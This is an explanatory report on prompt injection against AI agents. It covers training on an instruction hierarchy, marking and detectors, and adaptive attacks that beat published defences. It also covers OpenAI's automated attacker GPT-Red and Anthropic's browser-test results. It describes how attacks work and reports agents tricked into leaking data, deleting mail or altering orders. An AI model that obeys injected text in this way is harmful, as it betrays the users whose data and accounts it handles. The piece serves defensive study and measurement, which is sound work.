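Irarrázaval's assistant did not reveal its secret through 6,000 emails, even though nothing in a language model's design stops an email from acting as an instruction. Developers try to compensate by training models to recognise whose instructions to follow, and by adding detectors that look for injections in what a model reads. Some security specialists doubt that these methods can ever be completely reliable.

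### Why the flaw may be inherent

The argument for doubt has three premises:

1. Instructions and information reach the model through the same channel.
2. The model has no enforced boundary between them.
3. To do useful work, the model has to act on some of what it reads.

If all three are true, an attacker can always search for text that the model will mistake for an instruction, and no change to the model alone can guarantee that the search will fail.

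David C reaches this conclusion through a comparison with SQL injection. The remedy for SQL injection is a "parameterised query", which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. This works because a database treats commands and data as different things. A language model has no such built-in distinction, because a recruiter's request and a sentence in a candidate's CV both feed into the same prediction of the next token.

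David C thinks that prompt injection may never be preventable the way SQL injection is, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI was writing about the security of its own browser agent, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

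Neither statement rules out a very low failure rate, since a problem that causes one failure in a billion emails is also not fully solved. The argument shows that training can't provide the kind of guarantee a parameterised query does, but only measurement can show how often a trained model fails.

### The comparison with people

People also receive instructions and information through the same channel. An accounts clerk reads both the manager's requests and a fraudster's invoices, and has no built-in defense against a convincing lie. Clerks still learn to be suspicious, and companies let them handle the post. Perhaps a model can learn whom to obey in the same way.

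In March 2026, OpenAI predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would be better than a human at resisting social engineering, the manipulation of people into helping an attacker. It added that using such a model would not always be feasible or worth the cost.

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison does have limits. A lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but a popular model runs as many identical copies, so a lie that works on one will probably work on many others. A company also has other protections against a gullible clerk, such as a cap on refunds, that an agent may lack unless a developer adds them.

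The comparison also assumes that the model can tell who is speaking, as a clerk usually can. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might perceive that the text came from a web page and is therefore only information, or it might recognise a kind of attack it saw in training. A test of known attacks can't distinguish the two, but only the first should work against new kinds of attack.

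Their finding that models rely largely on a passage's style came from an experiment with ordinary web text. They put identical passages inside the role tags for the system prompt, the user, a tool and so on, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. On other text it still responded to style, so the models were evidently using the same internal signal for tags and style.

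This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ranked 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data by how strongly the model misidentified the source of the attacker's text. Attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70 percent in the group with the most. Training had not given the models they studied a dependable substitute for the enforced boundary they lack, though this doesn't prove that better training couldn't.

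How much a model needs to act on what it reads depends on its job. An assistant that handles incoming mail has to act on some of the requests in it, while one that counts unread messages can ignore them all.

### Training on an order of authority

OpenAI calls its ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes practice tasks that teach it to models. In each task, a high-ranking message sets a rule that software can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break it. The model earns a reward if its answer passes the check. Over many such tasks, reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, strengthens the model's tendency to follow the higher-ranking message when the two conflict.

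Software can grade these tasks reliably because the two messages plainly conflict. But much untrusted text, such as a client's request for a call, doesn't conflict with anything the user said, so a model can know the ranking perfectly and still misjudge what the user would want.

Anthropic trains Claude for browser work in a similar way. The training exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent.

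### Marking outside text

A developer can also help the model by marking which text came from outside. The simplest version, which needs no training, is to put markers around a document and tell the model that everything between them is data. Microsoft researchers call a family of such techniques Spotlighting, and David C says these techniques make injection harder. A related technique, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is less likely to fail to follow it.

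Other systems train the model on the markers. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) examines two from universities, StruQ and SecAlign. Both use reserved markers to separate instructions from data, and both filter those markers out of outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ trains the model on examples of legitimate instructions, which it should follow, and of instructions in the data section, which it should ignore. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the trusted instruction over answers that follow the one in the data section.

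The filter guarantees that the label is right, because outside text can't carry a false marker. But whether the model respects the label still depends on training. Hand-written attacks almost never worked on either system. Pandya and colleagues, who had full access to the models' internals, reached success rates of up to 70 percent. Outsiders have no such access to Claude or ChatGPT, but anyone can download an open model and study it.

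### Detectors that scan tool results

A detector outside the model checks each email or web page that a tool returns and estimates whether it contains an injection. If it raises an alarm, the software can remove the passage, stop the job or warn the model. In its browser extension, Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context and adjusts Claude's behaviour after an alarm. After Anthropic improved this system in November 2025, attack success rates in its browser tests fell to around 2 percent.

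Many published detectors are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Others test how the text affects a model's behavior. DataSentinel gives a separate model the outside text along with a trivial task involving a secret word. If the model fails the task, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the outside text probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

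Detectors have the most trouble with text that resembles ordinary business. OpenAI describes an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that used an email resembling a routine follow-up on company matters to try to get ChatGPT to pass on an employee's personal details. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says such well-developed attacks usually get past detectors because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A detector that sees only the email, for example, can't check whether the meeting it mentions happened.

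David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. David C also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Developers have often tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Two of the defences were mainly for jailbreaks and the rest for prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

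No type of defence held up:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had kept success rates as low as 1 percent against known attacks. The adaptive rate was above 95 percent for both.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2 percent to 96 percent. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.
- Among the four detectors, the rate was about 90 percent or more for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent for PIGuard.
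- MELON's rate was 76 percent against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 percent against one who knew how it worked.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues found much the same in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where all eight defences they tested failed more than half the time.

Most of the high attack success rates for agents in the Nasr study are the share of scenarios in which an automated search succeeded at least once in up to 800 tries. The search rarely needed that many. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

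The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted. Individual submissions failed much more often than the participants did as a group. In one scenario, 11.1 percent of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning and no defence, but only 0.4 percent worked with MELON added. That reduction helps somewhat against an attacker who makes only a few attempts.

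The competition is a poor way to compare defences, though. In another scenario, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7 percent) than without it (28.8 percent). Who took part and how hard they tried could explain the difference.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, because security engineers usually judge a defence by the strongest attack it must face. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They left out defences that set an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, since most of their attacks could not have worked against those.

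### The cost of false alarms

False alarms also do damage. If a detector removes a supplier's invoice because it contains the words "please update your records", the agent can't process the invoice. The next table shows, in percentages, how the defences affected Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, which CAISI also used.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a known attack | Success of the adaptive search |
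|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 |

With either Protect AI or PIGuard, the agent completed barely half as many tasks as before, but PIGuard blocked the known attack every time and was the hardest to beat. PromptGuard interfered little with the agent's work but did little to stop attacks. A developer can make a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks.

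Protect AI did worse with GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It cut the share of tasks completed from 72 to 42 percent and gave no measurable protection. The known attack never worked on this model even without a defence, and the adaptive search succeeded in 81 percent of scenarios with Protect AI, compared with 75 percent without it.

Even a much more accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack in every 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each real attack. Checking them at a minute each would take 550 hours. Attacks must be more common than that search could show, but even if they were 100 times as common, the detector would still raise about 330 false alarms for each one. People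 who receive that many false alarms soon stop reading them carefully.

Software can respond to an alarm without involving a person, for example by telling the model to be careful with a passage. This is less disruptive than deleting the passage, but it returns the final decision to the model.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Some kinds of training may still help, despite the failures in the Nasr study. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Models became meaningfully more resistant only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and then only to the kinds of attack it generated.

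OpenAI has adopted this approach. The attacking model behind the resignation letter, which the company described in December 2025, could test a draft attack in a simulator, see how the browser agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft before submitting it. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. Because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, OpenAI hoped to find weaknesses before they did.

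GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a larger version of the same idea. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the largest documented safety training run. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. Software chooses a task, such as handling email or writing code, and one of several defending models to do it.
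2. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, usually a single tool result or a few unimportant files.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises it.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach.
5. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task.
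6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. The training process adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The defender must also finish the user's task, so it can't earn its full reward by ignoring everything it reads. Using a variety of defenders matters too, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack that happened to work on that model.

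#### How GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It found a successful attack in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Practice against the target accounts for part of that gap. When GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, wrote attacks without testing them, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy but not yet against a strong automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would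 not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

#### From attacks to training

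OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, alongside that model's ordinary training. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red for several previous models. A stronger GPT-5 model should in turn be a better starting point and a harder opponent for the next attacker.

To check whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of attacks, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each area, and all the attacks on coding agents, out of training.

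GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 percent in its best one. In other tests, it failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, and none of people's successful attacks from the competition worked when the researchers reran them. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded. Comparing this figure with the 84 percent for GPT-5.1 doesn't show an improvement, because the GPT-5.1 figure is a share of scenarios, not attempts.

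OpenAI reports that this training did not reduce GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, and says it also tested whether the model refused legitimate requests. If the report is right, the training avoids the main drawback of the detectors, which block useful text along with attacks.

#### Learning the source or learning the attack

Ye and colleagues and an early version of GPT-Red independently discovered the same class of attack, which exploits a model's confusion about where text came from. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of direct injections of this kind in one test, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

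GPT-5.6 may have become much better at identifying who wrote a passage, or it may have learned to recognise this class of attack. The held-out coding tests somewhat favour the first explanation, because GPT-5.6 had not trained on any attacks in that area. However, GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both the training and those tests, and an attacker with different habits might do better. Applying the classifier from Ye and colleagues to GPT-5.6 would give more direct evidence, but that requires access to the model's internal activity, which only OpenAI has.

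The answer matters most for attacks unlike those used in training. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. GPT-5.6 may therefore have gained less protection against instructions in a scanned letter, or against a correspondent who builds up a false story over several emails.

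## The 11 percent figure and the measurements that followed

Anthropic has tested its browser agent repeatedly since August 2025, so its results give some idea of what a year of training and better detectors can achieve. In the first test, the Claude for Chrome pilot, attacks succeeded 11.2 percent of the time.

### What the 11.2 percent measured

For the pilot, Anthropic prepared 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios and ran the agent in autonomous mode, without the usual user approvals. New safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half, from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. The safeguards included better standing instructions on sensitive data and a block on some kinds of website, such as financial services. Anthropic had also begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. It did not say how much each measure contributed.

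The announcement does not name the model either. This makes later comparisons harder, because any improvement comes partly from a new model and partly from better safeguards around it.

Nor is the published rate a simple count of the 123 cases. Thirteen successes would be 10.6 percent and fourteen would be 11.4 percent, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs or left a few cases out. (The 11 percent that CAISI measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unrelated.)

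Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate", but noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. The usual approvals would presumably have stopped some attacks, so the figure applies to an early product in its riskiest setting. Anthropic also advised pilot users to avoid websites involving financial, legal or medical information, which includes many kinds of professional record.

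A separate "challenge" set covered four types of browser-specific attack, with the attacker's text in places such as form fields, the web address or the title of a tab. On this set the new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic had developed safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic also didn't give the size of the set, and a zero on a dozen cases would mean much less than on several hundred.

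### The original test falls to zero

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported an attack success rate of about 1 percent against the newly released Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker this time was a program that combined techniques known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic described 1 percent as a meaningful risk and opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers.

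The attacker changed between the 11.2 percent and 1 percent measurements, so the drop does not measure progress exactly. But Anthropic also tested the original pilot version of the extension against the new attacker, and the new version did substantially better.

By August 2026, when Anthropic released the extension to all paying users, the attacks in the evaluation it had first developed for the pilot no longer worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without detectors or classifiers. Anthropic then retired the evaluation.

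The test had changed over the year. Anthropic now ran the models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and left extended thinking on because it can't be turned off in Fable 5. It also used a more capable grader, and people reviewed the attacks that the grader counted as successful. The old grader had sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the change of grader may explain some of the drop from 1 percent to zero, but it can't plausibly explain the drop from 11.2 percent.

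The success rate on that test later fell below 11.2 percent. Rates rose again when Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests. From the November 2025 tests onwards, the rate counts only attacks that reached the model.

| Reported | Test | Model | Safeguards | Success rate (percent) |
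|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot | Not named | Before the new ones | 23.6 |
| August 2025 | Pilot | Not named | New pilot safeguards | 11.2 |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 version | About 1 |
| August 2026 | Original evaluation, updated | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | None | 0 |
| August 2026 | Harder set | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6 |
| August 2026 | Harder set | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 version | 16.7 |
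| August 2026 | Harder set | Opus 5 | None | 3.8 |
| August 2026 | Harder set | Opus 5 | Current version | 0 |
| August 2026 | Harder set | Fable 5 | Current version | 0.3 |

### Why the rate came back

With its November 2025 safeguards, Opus 4.5 scored about 1 percent on one test and 16.7 percent on the other, mainly because the attacks differed. The 16.7 percent figure is higher than the original 11.2 percent because the testers had become better at attacking browser agents, not because the agents had become less safe.

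This is likely to happen again because developers train new models on successful attacks. When an attack works against a current Claude model, Anthropic adds it to a library, which it uses to train later models and detectors. Each generation of models has therefore been trained on more attacks like those in the old test, and eventually models stop failing it. To learn anything more, the developer has to collect attacks that still work. These are mostly attacks that earlier training missed, so the first models tested on them do badly.

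The detectors followed the same pattern. On the harder set, the November 2025 safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 by only 0.9 percentage points, stopping about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They evidently caught few attacks other than those of 2025.

Progress also showed up without safeguards. On the same harder set, attacks succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against Opus 5. Both models faced the same kind of attack in the same product, so most of the difference probably comes from training. This drop is a better measure of a year's improvement than the fall from 11.2 percent to zero, because less changed between the two measurements.

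### Results for different tasks

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the tests run before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports prompt injection tests that Anthropic ran itself in coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the browsing tests used attacks by professional red-teamers.

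The next table gives the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The results for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, as reproduced on Superalign's blog. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the table uses the results with extended thinking.

| Reported | Model | Task | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0 | 0 |
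| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 62.8 | 0.8 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 32.5 | 10.0 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |

The coding results are as easy to misread as the browser results. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, but in July attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The increase seems more likely to come from a stronger attacker or harder scenarios than from a worse model.

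Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in all three July tests. In coding, though, Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models, then used it on the latest ones in the same scenarios. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, the attacker was better prepared for it than for Opus 5, and the coding comparison overstates Opus 5's improvement.

The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of them. The success rate over all attempts was 0.54 percent, or about 15 of 2,800. Because that one scenario accounted for 200 of the attempts, the success rate there was about 7.5 percent. An attacker whose goal resembled that scenario would succeed against Opus 5 much more often than the overall rate.

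The models' ranking also varied by task. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, with 0.93 percent of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.70 percent for Opus 5. In computer use, Opus 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5, with rates of 0.54 percent and 2.25 percent.

Extended thinking lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. A company that read only the coding results might turn on extended thinking for safety and make its browser agent easier to attack.

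### How much the browser zero proves

The Decoder covered the July result under the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, but this was true only with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes, Anthropic's term for detectors that scan tool results, with a classifier that checks actions, so an attack has to get past both.

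Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The safeguards made a much larger difference for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers to selected organisations. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 percent of the time without safeguards, eight times the rate for Opus 5, and never succeeded with auto mode.

Probes alone are much weaker. In the coding test, they cut the share of successful attempts by about two thirds for Opus 5 but by less than a tenth for Mythos 5. In computer use, they reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. That rise is probably due to chance, but the probes did not make the agent safe. The classifier was probably responsible for much of the improvement in the browser.

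When users turn auto mode off to approve actions personally, Claude Cowork still uses probes, but Anthropic left this configuration out of the browser test. The published rates cover a model with no safeguards, which Cowork users never have, and a model with all of them.

A result of zero also has a margin of error. If 2.3 percent of all similar scenarios were breakable, a sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about 5 percent of the time. The results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate how small the difference between zero and a low rate can be. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that this was also true of earlier versions. With full safeguards, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded against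 Fable 5 and none against Mythos 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that they were all in low-severity scenarios.

Some published rates depend on a single successful attack. Attackers broke Opus 4.8 with safeguards in one of 129 browser scenarios, or 0.8 percent, and succeeded only once in that scenario. One success in 1,290 attempts is just under 0.08 percent. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8, which appears to reflect the same success.

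A more serious uncertainty is whether the red-teamers had practised against the safeguards. Anthropic says its attackers refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not say whether auto mode was on. That kind of practice made a great difference in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Until skilled people have spent a long time attacking auto mode, the zero is good evidence about attacks designed for the model but weaker evidence about attacks designed for the whole product. Anthropic used to report a live bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when the card appeared.

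The browser test also covers only text that Claude sees on web pages, so even a perfect score on its 129 scenarios would be little evidence that Claude can resist attacks through files. VentureBeat describes one such attack on Claude Cowork by the security company PromptArmor. The user had connected Cowork to a folder that contained confidential documents and the attacker's file. Claude sent private data out through an Anthropic web address that the product was allowed to contact. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

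VentureBeat also writes that, according to Anthropic's system card, persistent attackers get through more than half the time. This probably refers to the 57.1 percent figure for Opus 4.6 in computer use with safeguards on. If so, the figure is the share of scenarios that attackers broke when they had 200 attempts at each (8 of 14), not the share of attacks that succeeded.

### Comparing one developer with another

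Buyers often want to know whether one company's agent is safer than another's. The best candidate for a common measure is Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic adopted it after its models came close to the top score on an older Gray Swan test. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI institutes, Anthropic and other model developers. It follows the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, but uses 28 new scenarios.

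All the scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. The main result is the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models and its rivals' for the Opus 5 card. OpenAI has also published results on a Gray Swan set, but not the same one. Someone who put the two companies' figures together would get a table like this:

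| Model | Company that reported the rate | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with a rate of 20.0 percent from Anthropic and 27.0 percent from OpenAI. The seven-point gap comes from a change in the test, not the model, and is twice the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Readers would miss this if the table left out the middle column or included only one of the two results for Sol.

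GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent on OpenAI's set and Opus 5's 2.0 percent on Anthropic's therefore don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack. Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, so Astra might have scored below 8.5 percent if Anthropic had tested it. But one model tested on both sets isn't enough to work out a conversion, since another model might do worse on Anthropic's.

OpenAI's results for Astra vary even more. In the company's internal tests, the model resisted 99.79 percent of injections, so 0.21 percent succeeded. On Gray Swan's set, attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time within 15 tries, about forty times as often. Both results can be right because the two tests use different attacks and the Gray Swan figure allows for repeated attempts.

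Comparisons within Anthropic's table are safer because one company ran the same attacks on every model, but the test conditions still differed. Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards should have helped those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was at a disadvantage because participants had attacked it in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

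The tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and was reporting on its own product, so a test by somebody without a stake in the result would be more convincing.

GPT-5.6 also has no single rate, because OpenAI offers it in three versions. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol (the most capable), 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna.

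GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red, did very well in OpenAI's own tests. But in Anthropic's results on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was about as vulnerable as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.0 percent compared with 20.8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red on previous models. Still, it is consistent with the worry that a model can become very good at resisting one attacker's style without improving as much against attacks that other people find.

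### Instructions in pasted text

Rates also go out of date with each new model. The models in these tables are all older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 5 in some ways and worse in another, so a newer model may be less safe in some respects than the one it replaces.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released on 22 September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it also tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on a Gray Swan benchmark.

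Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, with one exception. When users paste text into their own prompts, the model follows malicious instructions in that text more often than earlier models did. Digital Matters notes that the card calls this a regression from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The summary does not give the size of the change.

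The two findings are compatible because Anthropic defines prompt injection in the Opus 5 card as a malicious instruction in a tool result. Pasted text is not a tool result, so a model can improve on every test that fits this definition while getting worse at handling the same text in the user's message.

Users can easily miss the difference. Suppose a clinic receives a referral letter that contains an outsider's instruction to an AI. If a doctor asks the assistant to open the letter from the record system, the text arrives as a tool result, so the role tag marks it as outside material and the probes can scan it. If the doctor instead copies the letter into the chat and asks for a summary, it arrives under the doctor's own role tag. The model then has to work out from the wording alone where the doctor's request ends and the letter begins, and probes that inspect tool results may never scan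 the text.

Pasting text into a chatbot is very common, and it probably feels safer than giving an agent access to a mailbox. It is safer in one respect, because the doctor has chosen a single document and a chatbot without tools can't send it anywhere. But the letter can still distort the summary, and if the assistant has tools, the letter may lead it to use them.

Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists this behaviour among the problems developers may notice and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages. A developer can build that into an application, for example by providing a separate box for documents. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window would have to know to add the marks by hand. Marking is also one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke most easily, so it should help more against careless attacks than skilled ones.

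### Cheaper models behind expensive ones

Developers' flagship models usually get the best scores, but companies often use cheaper models for repetitive work such as sorting tickets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. It costs 90 percent less than the previous Haiku model for requests of up to 100,000 tokens.

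Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen. A clinic or law firm might well use an agent this way with old software that an AI can't connect to by other means.

A buyer may not know that a cheaper model is involved. Haiku 5.5 can work as a subagent, to which a larger model such as Opus 5.5 delegates part of a coding job. The buyer could then look up the success rate for Opus 5.5 when Haiku 5.5 reads the stranger's file.

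## Limiting what an assistant can do after reading untrusted text

Training and detectors are meant to keep a model from obeying outsiders. The alternative is to assume that a model will sometimes obey them, and to restrict what it can do as a result. A company can set these restrictions in advance, even if it doesn't know which model will read a stranger's file.

Software can enforce a restriction without judging any text. If an assistant has no tool for deleting mail, no email can get it to delete any. But users need most of the tools an attacker could misuse.

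### Two rules about permissions

Willison (2025) proposes a simpler rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which is that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out all at once. EchoLeak depended on all three, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of data theft. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

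This rule covers only theft. In Anthropic's mailbox deletion test, Claude did its damage without sending anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too, because it counts changing things as well as sending them. Meta lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (alter something that lasts, such as a file or a bank balance) or communicate externally.

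An agent may have no more than two of these three in one session. If a job needs all three, Meta calls for human supervision or another reliable check.

An agent's capabilities can also change partway through a session. For example, it might search the web while it has no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens the company's internal files. Untrusted text from the web would still be in its context but could no longer cause a leak. Starting a new session clears that text, unless the agent carries over notes that contain it.

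### What three assistants would lose

The table shows what each assistant could still do after losing one of Meta's three properties.

| Assistant | Without untrusted text | Without private data or sensitive systems | Without the power to change or send things |
|---|---|---|---|
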